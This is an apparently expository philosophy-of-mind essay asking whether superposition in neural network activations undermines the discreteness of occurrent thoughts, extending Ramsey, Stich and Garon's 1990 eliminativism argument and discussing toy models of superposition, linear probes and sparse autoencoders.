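# Superposition in neural activations and whether occurrent thoughts are discrete

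## The argument that neural networks hold no separate beliefs

An occurrent thought is a mental state that has content and is active now, such as judging that it is raining. People ordinarily count such thoughts one by one. A woman at a bus stop can judge that it is raining, notice that the bus is late, and then forget the rain while she keeps worrying about the bus. To call thoughts discrete is to claim that the thoughts we count this way are separate states in the thinker, each of which can come, go and have effects separately from the rest.

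Neural networks challenge the claim that beliefs and thoughts are discrete, because they can represent several items at once with the same units or connections. Researchers call this superposition. Where it occurs, no part of the network belongs to one item alone. In a well-known argument about long-term beliefs, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990, *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*) claimed that networks of a certain sort store everything they have learned in one set of connections, and that nothing in such a network could be the separate beliefs of common sense. Whether a similar argument applies to currently active thoughts is a further question. Language models have made it relevant, since a single list of numbers in those models seems to represent many contents at once.

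### Standing beliefs and occurrent thoughts

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking a proposition to be true. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. People can believe something without attending to it, and adults believe far more than they can have in mind at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous but seldom has the thought. His belief is occurrent while the thought is on his mind and otherwise only a standing belief, which philosophers also call dispositional.

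What makes a state occurrent is less settled than the example suggests. Bartlett (2018), in *Occurrent states*, complains that philosophers constantly appeal to the distinction but have never explained it in much detail. He rejects two existing accounts, that occurrent states are the conscious ones and that they are the manifestations of dispositions. He proposes instead that they are the active ones. On this account, one can ask about an artificial network's occurrent states without first deciding whether the network is conscious.

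A common picture, which the Stanford entry calls the warehouse model, links standing and occurrent beliefs. Someone has a standing belief when a representation with the right content is stored in memory, and has the occurrent belief when they retrieve that representation and use it in reasoning or planning. On this picture, occurrent thoughts are discrete because each one comes from retrieving a separate item from memory. If memory holds no separate items, the claim that thoughts are discrete needs some other support.

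### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network stores what it knows in its weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the standard account. A network consists of layers of connected units, and each connection has a numerical weight. Each unit applies a fixed function to the weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over millions or billions of examples, until the network does its task well. After training, the weights stay the same whatever the input, so they are the natural place for lasting knowledge.

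Activations are the values that a network's units take on for a particular input. The values of one layer, listed in order, form an activation vector, which changes with the input. A layer of four units has an activation vector of four numbers. In a large language model, the vector often has thousands.

Most language models today are transformers, networks that learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A transformer first turns each token into a vector that is the same wherever the token appears. Successive layers then revise the vector using its context, through two operations. Attention brings in information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for instance, attention lets the vector for "it" take in information from "class". The feed-forward sublayer then processes each token's vector separately.

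The running vector for a token is its residual stream, a term for which later papers cite Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. One step of it, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), is

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{FFN}}$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector entering layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of attention and the feed-forward sublayer. The layer adds these to the vector instead of overwriting it. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the final-layer vector at the current position, so anything that influences the next token has to be in that vector.

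A transformer can still keep the contents of its vector in separate places. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes how people build transformers by hand. When the vector is long enough, they typically let each layer write only to entries that are still zero. Each entry is then set only once, and every later layer can read it. Whether a trained transformer does this has to be tested, since nobody chooses its weights with that aim.

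### What the 1990 argument claims

Ramsey and colleagues argue that if a certain family of network models gives the right account of human belief and memory, then eliminativism about propositional attitudes is true. Propositional attitudes are the states that people report with a "that" clause, such as believing that the train is late or hoping that it is. Eliminativism about them is the view that no such states exist, just as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once invoked to explain burning, turned out not to exist.

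Ramsey, Stich and Garon don't argue for the "if" part of their conditional, that the network models are correct. In 1990 they thought it too early to tell how well the models would do. They also accept that a reader who finds it preposterous to deny beliefs may reject the models for that reason. They therefore expected Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had attacked connectionism (the programme of modelling the mind with such networks), to welcome the conditional.

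Ramsey and colleagues need to show that the new models contain nothing that beliefs could plausibly be. Showing that common-sense psychology is a poor theory would not be enough. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody infers that the planets he spoke of do not exist, and we still accept that temperature exists after reducing it to the motion of molecules. They know of no general rule for deciding when a theory is so wrong that the things it describes do not exist, and they call the verdict a judgement call. This is a real weakness, since philosophers differ a good deal over how wrong people can be about a thing and still be talking about it. Ramsey and colleagues can still identify the features that beliefs must have if common sense is right, and look for those features in a network.

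Ramsey, Stich and Garon use the term "propositional modularity" for three features of beliefs, desires and similar states. These states are functionally discrete, they are semantically interpretable (each has a meaning, and has its effects because of that meaning), and they help produce other attitudes and ultimately behaviour.

When people talk about forgetting, they treat beliefs as discrete. It makes sense to say that Henry woke from a nap having completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but having forgotten nothing else. Beliefs still depend on one another in some ways. Henry could never have had this belief without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators, and when he learns where the keys are, he may or may not also conclude that they are not in his jacket. But a person with the necessary background knowledge can gain or lose one belief while the rest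 stay the same.

The example of Inspector Clouseau illustrates the causal side of the argument. The butler has told him that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief would be enough to expose the butler, and Clouseau concludes that the man is lying. People assume that there is a fact about whether he drew this conclusion from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and that ordinary empirical work can find out which. Clouseau may have long believed that the hotel was closed without that belief playing any part in this inference.

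Ramsey and colleagues give a parallel example about desire. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she could do either by going to her office. She goes, perhaps only because she wants to talk to the assistant, although her desire to send e-mail might have been enough on its own.

Many older models of memory fit all this. In a semantic network of the kind Allan Collins and Ross Quillian developed, each proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one node without changing the others. It also makes sense to ask whether a given search through the network activated the proposition that cats have paws.

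### Networks A and B

The argument applies only to models that meet three conditions. Their information is spread across the connection weights. Their hidden units, the ones between input and output, do not individually represent anything easy to name. And their makers offer them as theories of cognition that compete with semantic networks, not as accounts of the machinery on which a semantic network might run. Because of the last condition, someone who thinks the brain's network implements a system of sentence-like beliefs at a higher level does not accept the "if" part of the argument and need not accept its conclusion.

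As an example, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to tell true from false among sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish. It has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. Ten of the propositions are true (such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills") and six are false (such as "Cats have fins" and "Fish have fleas"). Each proposition is encoded as a string of sixteen ones and zeros, the first eight for the animal and the last eight for the feature, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. Back-propagation, a standard learning procedure, adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

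Nothing in the trained network stands for the proposition that dogs have fur. The input codes help explain why. The codes for dogs, cats and fish all begin with two ones, so the first two input units are on for every proposition. If each input unit feeds each hidden unit, as is usual, those two units have eight outgoing weights, and all eight contribute to every answer the network gives. "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur" share six of their eight active input units. Altering one of the shared weights to make the network forget that dogs have fur also affects its other answers, so the network has no simple counterpart to Henry's nap.

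The network had only four hidden units for sixteen propositions, so its design guaranteed that propositions would share units. But Ramsey and colleagues rest their case on the more general point that each weight helps to encode many propositions, and the information about each proposition is spread over many weights. They therefore hold that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of one particular proposition played a causal role in a given answer. People assume that the same question about Clouseau's beliefs does have an answer.

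Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B in the same way as Network A, on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". If two semantic networks differed by one proposition, anyone could point to the added node. But Networks A and B differ in many places throughout, and none of those differences is the belief that fish have eggs.

Networks A and B have both learned that dogs have fur. A third network trained on a few more propositions, or a few fewer, will also learn this, but its weights will differ from those of A and B as much as theirs differ from each other. Described in connectionist terms, these networks share no property that could appear in a scientific law. Common-sense psychology, by contrast, treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a real kind about which we can generalise.

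Critics objected that these are toy networks and doubted that they would scale to thousands of propositions. They also pointed out that Henry can be told once where the keys are and remember, whereas a network like A would need wholesale retraining to learn one new fact. Ramsey and colleagues answer part of this by showing that Network A does generalise. It correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though they had trained it on neither. Their main answer is that they claim only what would follow if networks of this sort were good models of human memory, so showing that they are bad models does not refute the claim.

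The logic is valid, but it means that the paper alone gives people no reason to doubt that they have beliefs. Language models are different, because engineers built them to store their long-term knowledge in trained weights. It is still unclear whether that knowledge is as inseparable as the knowledge in Network A appears to be, and Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding a hidden discrete encoding would seriously undermine their argument.

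### Three tests for thoughts active together

The argument so far concerns what a network stores. The 1990 paper considers activation patterns only as candidates for beliefs, and rejects them because they do not last. Below, this report extends the argument from standing beliefs to occurrent thoughts, a step Ramsey and colleagues did not take and may not have wanted. The extension is natural to try because Clouseau's inference seems to require more than one thought at a time, since he has to combine what the butler said about the hotel with the fact that the hotel is closed.

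Suppose, then, that several thoughts are active in a system at once. Propositional modularity, rewritten for this case, yields three tests.

1. Presence: each thought can be there or not while the others stay.
2. Content: each thought has its own content, so that something about the state of the system answers to that thought in particular.
3. Causal role: each thought can act while another, equally active, stays idle.

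The presence test is the one suggested by the example of Henry's keys. Like the original, it tolerates some dependence between neighbours, but it still rules out some forms of representation. Some philosophers hold that the mind represents the world in something like maps. The Stanford entry notes that moving a mountain further north on a map also changes its distance from the coast and the direction one must walk from it to the oasis. The map has definite contents about all three, but one cannot change the mountain's position without changing the others.

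The same entry illustrates the content test with an imaginary organism. One of its inner states, alpha, has the function of indicating that P. Another, beta, has the function of indicating that P and Q. The two states share no structure, so beta does not contain alpha. When the organism is in beta alone, it represents a situation in which P holds, but no part or aspect of its state has only the content P. If an observer listed two thoughts, that P and that Q, the division between them would not correspond to any division in the organism's internal state.

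The causal test requires more than the 1990 version did. In the 1990 version, a standing belief that plays no part in an inference can simply be dormant, as when Clouseau knows about the hotel but doesn't have it in mind. In the new version, he has both the closed hotel and the cancelled train in mind, and concludes from the hotel alone that the butler is lying. If occurrent states are the active ones, as Bartlett proposes, the thought of the train must have some effect, perhaps making Clouseau wonder how he will get home. But it must play no part in his conclusion about the butler.

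Alice's case shows why such a test is hard to run. Her wish to send e-mail played no part in her going to the office, but it might have sent her there if she had lacked the other wish. Similarly, if an experimenter blocks Clouseau's thought of the hotel and he still suspects the butler, the thought of the hotel may still have caused his original suspicion. The thought of the train may have caused the suspicion only because the thought of the hotel was blocked.

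Passing all three would show that a system's active states are separate, but not that they are thoughts. Millière and Buckner describe a range of positions on whether language models have propositional attitudes at all, from calling the idea a category error, to treating it as a useful fiction, to taking it literally.

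## The view that activations are superposed just as weights are

A common reply to Ramsey, Stich and Garon's 1990 argument gives up standing beliefs but keeps occurrent thoughts. On this reply, long-term knowledge may be stored together in one set of weights, but each occurrent thought is its own pattern of activation. The reply fails if one pattern can hold several thoughts at once. According to the parity view, it can, much as one set of weights holds many pieces of knowledge. Whatever the argument shows about beliefs would then apply to thoughts too.

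### What superposition means

The philosopher Tim van Gelder gave the older definition in his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989). He said that when connectionists call a representation distributed, they mean that several contents occupy the same space, so that a single point in the space of possible representations stands for many contents at once.

Van Gelder returned to the question in papers of 1991 and 1992. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a textbook chapter that recounts the 1991 paper, he began with a weaker idea. Connectionists often call a representation distributed when it is merely extended, meaning that many units help to represent one item. Extension protects a network from damage, because the item survives the loss of any one unit. But a mental image may also extend over many neurons, and it would be odd to call an image distributed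 in the connectionists' sense. Van Gelder therefore required superposition, in which the same resources represent two contents. He added that superposition comes in degrees, since two contents may share only some of their resources.

His definition covers both activations and weights. His examples are different items held as patterns of activity over the same units, and "multiple different associations encoded in one set of weights". In a later reference article, *Distributed vs. local representation*, he describes the 1992 paper as defining distribution by how represented items correspond to the resources that represent them, and allows that this general approach may be misguided.

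Sharing resources does not by itself make contents inseparable. As LibreTexts points out, semantic networks of the Collins and Quillian kind also meet van Gelder's definition of superposition, because one feature can help to represent several concepts. One node for "has wings" might serve both robins and canaries. Yet Ramsey and colleagues chose these networks as their example of a memory that holds separate beliefs.

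Researchers who study language models use a stricter definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats an activation vector as a sum of features. A feature is a property or concept, such as "this word refers to a dog". Each feature has its own direction, and when it is active it adds that direction to the vector, scaled by its strength. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, so if a network represents more than $m$ features, some of their directions must overlap, which the paper calls superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading of one feature picks up part of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, adds the condition that some decoder can still recover the features, since otherwise any set of overlapping directions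 would count as superposition.

The two definitions differ on a simple case. Suppose a layer has two units and two features, one pointing along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both units take part in both features, so van Gelder's definition applies. But the directions are at right angles, so a weighted sum of the two units recovers either feature exactly, whatever the value of the other. Turning the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own unit. In the informal note *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023), one of the *Toy Models* researchers, calls this a trivial way of being distributed and sets it aside. It doesn't threaten the discreteness of thoughts either, since each content can be present or absent without affecting how the other is read. The parity view therefore needs superposition in the stricter sense.

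### The same cross term in activations and weights

The case for parity rests on a short calculation. Let $w_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and let $f_i$ be its strength, which is zero when the feature is inactive. The activation vector is

$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i$$

The simplest way to read feature $j$ is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the vector's entries. If the weights are the entries of $w_j$, the result is

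$$w_j \cdot h = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i \,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The first term is the strength we want, and the second is interference from the other features. Each of them contributes its own strength multiplied by its overlap with $w_j$, and the overlap is zero when the two directions are at right angles.

Now take a simple memory held in weights. An associative memory stores pairs, each made of a cue $x_k$ and an answer $y_k$, by adding them all into one matrix of weights:

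$$W = \sum_k y_k x_k^{\top}$$

To recall the answer to cue $x_j$, also of length 1, the network multiplies the cue by the matrix:

$$W x_j = y_j + \sum_{k \neq j} y_k \,(x_k \cdot x_j)$$

The associative memory returns the right answer plus a cross term of the same form, in which every other stored answer contributes in proportion to the overlap between its cue and the one presented. Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained their Network A by a different method, so its weights are not a simple sum like the memory's. But the memory has the property they objected to, since every stored pair helps to set the same weights.

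One remaining difference is that only currently active features can interfere in an activation vector, while every pair stored in the weights can interfere with every recall, even when that pair is not being recalled.

As a rough illustration, suppose the vector has 4,000 entries and the feature directions are random. Two such directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{4000}$, or 0.016. Contributions from different features partly cancel, so $K$ other features at strength 1 produce an error of about $\sqrt{K/4000}$, which is 0.1 for 40 features and 0.5 for 1,000. The same formula applies to the memory. If its cues are random vectors with 4,000 entries, the error in the recalled vector is about $\sqrt{K/4000}$ times as long as the correct answer, where $K$ is now the number of other pairs the memory has ever stored. The error is as long as the answer with 4,000 other pairs and about sixteen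 times as long with a million. These figures don't estimate a transformer's errors, because a transformer has many layers and learns its weights by a better method. But they show why a network could hold a moment's thoughts fairly accurately and its long-term knowledge much less so.

In real networks the two kinds of superposition may also be connected. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that if two layers both hold their features in superposition, the weights between them must be in superposition too. Many of the effective weights from features in one layer to features in the next will then reflect accidental overlap between directions rather than connections that help the network do its task. Olah and colleagues describe the note as very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it. If they are right, the parity view understates the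 link, because superposition in the activations is one source of superposition in the weights.

### Three features in a plane

A small example shows what interference does. Draw three arrows of length 1 from one point on a flat sheet, at 120 degrees to each other, and let each stand for a feature. Two arrows at that angle have an overlap of −0.5. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the smallest possible worst overlap among $d$ unit directions in $m$ dimensions:

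$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

For three directions in two dimensions it gives exactly 0.5, so no other arrangement does better.

One can read the features by taking the overlap of the vector with each arrow and replacing any negative result with zero, which neural networks commonly do with a function called a ReLU.

| Strengths of features 1, 2, 3 | Readings before the cut | Readings after the cut |
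|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| (2, 2, 1) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The decoder recovers a single active feature exactly, because the interference it causes is all negative and the cut removes it. When two features are equally active, the decoder reads each at half its true strength. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the vector is zero, just as when none is active, so no decoder can tell those two cases apart.

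The strengths (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) also produce the same vector, because adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the sum. A decoder can still recover the strengths if it assumes that at most two features are ever active. From the readings 0.5, 0.5 and −1, it would correctly infer (1, 1, 0) rather than the half-strength values. But if the true strengths were (2, 2, 1), the same inference would be wrong, and the mistake would be undetectable from the vector. Decoding therefore has to assume that few features are active, or, in researchers' terms, that features are sparse.

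In the 1980s, the brain theorist Christoph von der Malsburg described a similar problem, which he called the superposition catastrophe. Suppose four thoughts are the patterns 1100, 0011, 1010 and 0101 over four units that are either on or off. Each is easy to recognise alone. But the first two together turn on all four units, and so do the last two, so the pattern 1111 does not show which pair is present. Von der Malsburg was also concerned with binding, the question of which active items belong together, which arises even when every item can be identified.

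A network can avoid the catastrophe by sharing fewer units between contents. In a 2014 paper summarised in the online notes *Superposition Catastrophe*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues trained a recurrent network (one that feeds its activity back into itself) on a vocabulary of 30 words. Its hidden units learned to respond selectively when the network had to code several things at once and could confuse them, but not when the letter coding ruled out ambiguity. On this evidence, the need to keep several contents active together makes a network more likely to use separate units for separate contents, which the parity view does not predict.

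### Why sparse features can share dimensions

The smallest case has two features and a single number to represent them. Suppose each feature is on with probability $p$, independently of the other. The network could use the number for one feature and ignore the other, or it could let one feature push the number up to 1 and the other push it down to −1. Shi and colleagues calculate the average total error for each choice. Ignoring a feature produces an error whenever that feature is on, for an average of $p$. Sharing the number produces errors only when both features are on and cancel, for an average of $2p^2$. Sharing is therefore better whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.05$, for example, it reduces the average error from 0.05 to 0.005.

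The nonlinear cut is essential here because, when one feature is on, a linear readout of the other gives a spurious negative value that only something like a ReLU can discard. With a linear readout alone, the best possible prediction accounts for only half the variation in each feature, no matter how rare the features are.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, if we allow a fixed small overlap. If someone picks a million directions at random in 4,000 dimensions, even the worst pair will overlap by only about 0.1. So the number of dimensions in a network's activation vector hardly limits how many features the network might represent.

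The number of features it can represent at the same time is a separate question. Shi and colleagues stress that directions can be well separated in pairs and still produce sums that nobody can decode, as in the triangle. In their comparison, if up to $k$ features are active together and one fixed linear readout has to work for every combination, the vector must be roughly $k^2$ long, ignoring slower-growing factors. Going from 10 active features to 20 then takes about four times the length. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each vector needs a length that grows only in proportion to $k$. A single network layer is closer to the fixed readout than to the search, since it only takes weighted sums and applies a simple function to each.

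Olah explains the trade-off with a standard example of coloured shapes. Four binary units have 16 possible patterns, enough for every combination of four colours and four shapes if only one object is present. But that code cannot represent a red circle and a blue square together. A code with one unit for each colour and each shape needs eight units, but it can represent any mix of colours and shapes. In general, $m$ binary units can hold $m$ features that combine in every possible way, or exponentially many items that never occur together. If only a few features occur together at a time, the number the units can hold is between these two.

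Thoughts seem to fit that middle case. A person can have any of an enormous number of thoughts but has only a few at once. So a mind or a network could have far more possible thoughts than dimensions and still keep its current thoughts fairly distinct from one another.

### What trained toy models do

Elhage and colleagues used networks small enough to inspect completely to test whether training produces such arrangements. They built artificial inputs in which every entry is a known feature. Each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list of features into a shorter vector and is trained to rebuild the original list using the same directions, an adjustable offset for each feature and a ReLU. Training penalises errors on important features more heavily. For comparison, they also trained a version without the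 ReLU.

With 20 features and a vector of five numbers, the version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when features were always active, but kept more of them as they became sparser. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in opposite pairs like the one above, and eventually all the features did. A smaller network with five features and a vector of two numbers kept two features when all were always active. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

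Larger runs, with 400 equally important features and a vector of 30 numbers, produced triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is partly a quirk of the toy model, but researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the basic results and published comments alongside the paper. The Redwood group also found that the conditions for superposition changed a good deal with the activation function.

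A network can also avoid interference by leaving features out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same kind of model with all features equally important and counts how many the trained network represents. The features' directions can all be at right angles if there are no more of them than the vector has dimensions; otherwise some must overlap. Overlap can occur whether the network drops some features or represents them all. The amount of overlap therefore depends on how many features the network learns to represent.

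The experiments on related features matter most for occurrent thoughts, because thoughts that occur together are often about related things. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent two sets of ten features in a vector of ten numbers. The features within a set always occurred together. The network gave the features in each set directions nearly at right angles to one another, and let the two sets overlap. So features that were active together barely interfered, even though the network had twice as many features as dimensions. This counts against a simple parity between thoughts and beliefs, since training can place the overlap where it interferes least with the features active at any given moment. When there was too little room, the network gave related features similar directions, so that activating one raised the reading of the other. With less room still, it merged the pair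 into one direction for their sum and lost the difference between them.

Networks can also compute with superposed features. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden units to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. The task takes two units per feature if features don't share units, so 40 units could handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse, the network learned a useful approximation for more than 20, using units that each responded to several features. A network therefore need not separate superposed contents into different units before using them.

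### Whether trained language models do it

The evidence from full-sized language models is less direct. Elhage and colleagues point first to polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and are common in language models. Superposition would explain them, but so would other causes. Shi and colleagues note that rotating the axes makes every unit respond to several features even when all the feature directions are at right angles. They also cite work in which random starting weights produced polysemantic units in networks that had room for every feature. To establish superposition, a researcher would have to show that one decoder recovers more features than the activation vector has dimensions. This requires a list of the real features, which the experimenter supplies in toy models but which is usually unknown for a trained language model.

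A second argument is based on how much language models know. They have information about people so obscure that their names make up less than one in a million words of text. If each such person had a feature, there would be a huge number of very sparse features, and these conditions produced superposition in the toy models. I find this persuasive for weights and less so for activations. A model could store facts about an obscure chemist in its weights and, when the name comes up, activate a few general features such as "scientist" and "Belgian". It would then need no separate direction for the chemist.

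Olah and colleagues offer a more specific sign. They trained two toy models on the same task from different random starting points. The weights that served the task agreed across the two models, while the interference weights were unrelated. An earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model found a similar pattern in the weights that connect the model's features to output words. This suggests that interference occurs in at least one small model trained on real text, though the patterns match only in general appearance.

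Many researchers now assume superposition in language models. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, state it in their first sentence, then use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the language models Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they removed directions they had linked to particular output words, one at a time. In 88 to 100 per cent of comparisons, this changed the linked word's score more than removing another direction of matched size did. The result shows that single directions in an activation vector can have specific effects, but not that the model has more features than dimensions, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary.

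Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue against a common inference in this literature, that functions are inseparable if single units serve several of them. They trained recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and looked for parts of the activation space that they could delete to damage one task and spare another. In one type of network, deleting sets of units never separated the two tasks they compared (a separation score of 0.00). The score rose to 0.37 after they rotated the space, and to 0.47 with a more flexible linear map. So a network can look thoroughly mixed unit by unit and still be fairly separable. But these were whole tasks, which a network performs on different occasions, and two thoughts present in one vector are harder to separate.

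It is also uncertain whether each feature corresponds to one direction. Shi and colleagues cite studies finding that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions. Nobody knows how common such cases are. If they are common, counting directions will give the wrong number of contents, though contents that take up several dimensions can also overlap.

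### Presence and content in a crowded vector

Suppose that a language model's activations are in superposition and, for simplicity, that each direction carries a whole thought. Whether active features combine into propositions is a separate problem.

In the triangle, thoughts fail the presence test because adding one can disturb the rest. If the woman at the bus stop thinks that it is raining and that the bus is late, and then adds an equally strong thought that the shop is shut, all three disappear. In 4,000 dimensions with random directions, adding one thought typically shifts the reading of another by only 0.016. If 40 others are active, the total error is about 0.1, and a rule that counts a thought as present when its reading exceeds 0.5 will almost never go wrong. If 1,000 others are active, the error is about 0.5, and the same rule will miss a thought that is present about one time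 in six. So the result of the test depends on how many thoughts are active together.

The test allows some dependence between beliefs that are related in content, such as Henry's beliefs about his keys and his jacket. Interference, however, connects thoughts whose directions happen to overlap, even if one is about the weather and the other about algebra. It can also cause false readings. In the toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that small, deliberately chosen changes to the input did more than three times as much damage once superposition had formed, because many slight changes to other features can add up to a large error in one.

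A defender of discrete thoughts could answer that presence depends on the strengths $f_i$ and that the readings are only evidence about them. Removing one term from the sum leaves the others unchanged. But the vector does not always determine the strengths. In the triangle, the strengths (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) give the same vector, so the vector does not determine whether the third thought is present. Something else has to determine that, such as the input that produced the vector or the assumption that few features are active. The defender can therefore define presence by the readings, which the vector determines but which interfere with one another, or by the strengths, which are independent but which the vector may not determine.

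A superposed vector does better on the content test than the imaginary organism, whose state beta had no part that meant only P. The vector for two thoughts is the sum of the vectors for each, and a unit in the next layer can respond to one of them by taking a weighted sum along its direction. But the vector can be divided in more than one way, just as an arrow in a plane is the sum of many different pairs of arrows. The relevant directions are those that the rest of the network writes and reads, so which part of the vector corresponds to a thought depends partly on the network around it. Where training has merged two related features into one direction, no part corresponds to either alone, and the vector fails the test completely.

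Parity can also be used to argue that beliefs are separate, which its supporters may not welcome. If the terms $f_i w_i$ count as separate thoughts, the terms $y_k x_k^{\top}$ in the associative memory have some claim to count as separate beliefs, since the right cue will recover each one with some error. These terms would then be the kind of hidden discrete encoding that Ramsey and colleagues conceded would count against their argument. Someone who accepts parity can therefore reason from inseparable beliefs to inseparable thoughts or from separable thoughts to separable beliefs. But fewer items interfere in a vector, which has to keep apart only what is active now, than in the weights, which have to keep apart everything the network has learned. This is a reason to treat the two cases differently and count thoughts as more separable than beliefs.

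## The view that sparse features restore discrete thoughts

Ramsey and colleagues considered the objection that their networks might hold separate beliefs in a form nobody had noticed. The objector compares the networks to a computer running a word processor, which may scatter parts of one sentence across memory addresses linked in complicated ways. Someone who read every address would struggle to locate a particular sentence, yet a person who understood the system could erase that sentence and leave the others untouched. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out a hidden encoding of this kind and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. But they held that the critic must show that such an encoding is likely, not just possible.

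Since 2023 researchers have had a candidate for such an encoding in the activations of language models. They rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary that may hold millions. On the sparse-feature view, a model's active contents are mixed in its units but separate in the dictionary, just as the sentences are scattered over the computer's memory but can be erased separately. If this view is right, occurrent thoughts could be discrete even though activations are in superposition.

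The view also exposes a gap in the 1990 discussion of activation patterns. When Network A processed "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units took the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and some critics proposed that this pattern was the network's belief that dogs have fur. Part of the reply was that a network has at most one activation pattern at a time, whereas people have many beliefs. But if one pattern can carry several contents, a network is not limited to one thought at a time.

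### Linear probes

The older tool for finding a content in an activation vector is the linear probe, which researchers train on labelled examples. To test whether a layer represents cats, they record its activation vectors $h$ for many inputs, some about cats and some not. They then fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for the cat inputs and negative for the others. If the probe sorts new inputs correctly, the vectors carry information about cats.

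Probes can also read whole propositions. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello and then trained probes on its activations. One probe, for example, detected whether there was a black tile on square e4. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probe's reading switched from black to white, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. Without this test, they could not have ruled out that the probe had picked up a correlation that the rest of the network ignores.

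However, probes cannot be used to count contents. Suppose that "it is raining" and "the bus is late" each add their own direction to a vector, at a fixed strength. Probes for rain and for lateness will both work. A probe for the conjunction will work too, because the sum of the two readings passes a suitable threshold only when both contents are present. The success of all three probes leaves open whether the model has two thoughts or three. Probes also detect only the contents that researchers think to look for. Chalmers wants "thought logging", a running record of the important propositional attitudes in an AI system, which requires a method that itself produces the list of contents.

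### How a sparse autoencoder works

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains how to get such a list. Superposition helps a network only if its features are rarely active, so one can search for a set of directions that lets every activation vector be written approximately as a sum of a few of them. Mathematicians had studied this problem for decades as sparse dictionary learning.

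A sparse autoencoder is a small network that solves the problem approximately. Researchers train it on a large collection of activation vectors from a language model whose weights they leave alone. It has two layers. The first, the encoder, gives each dictionary entry $i$ a strength:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of weights for that entry and $b_i$ an offset, and the ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the vector from these strengths. Each entry has a direction $d_i$, and $c$ is an offset common to all inputs:

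$$\hat{h} = c + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount proportional to the strength of each active entry. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more entries than the vector has dimensions could reconstruct the same vector in infinitely many ways, most of them using many entries. The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the direction, prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by making its strengths small and its directions long.

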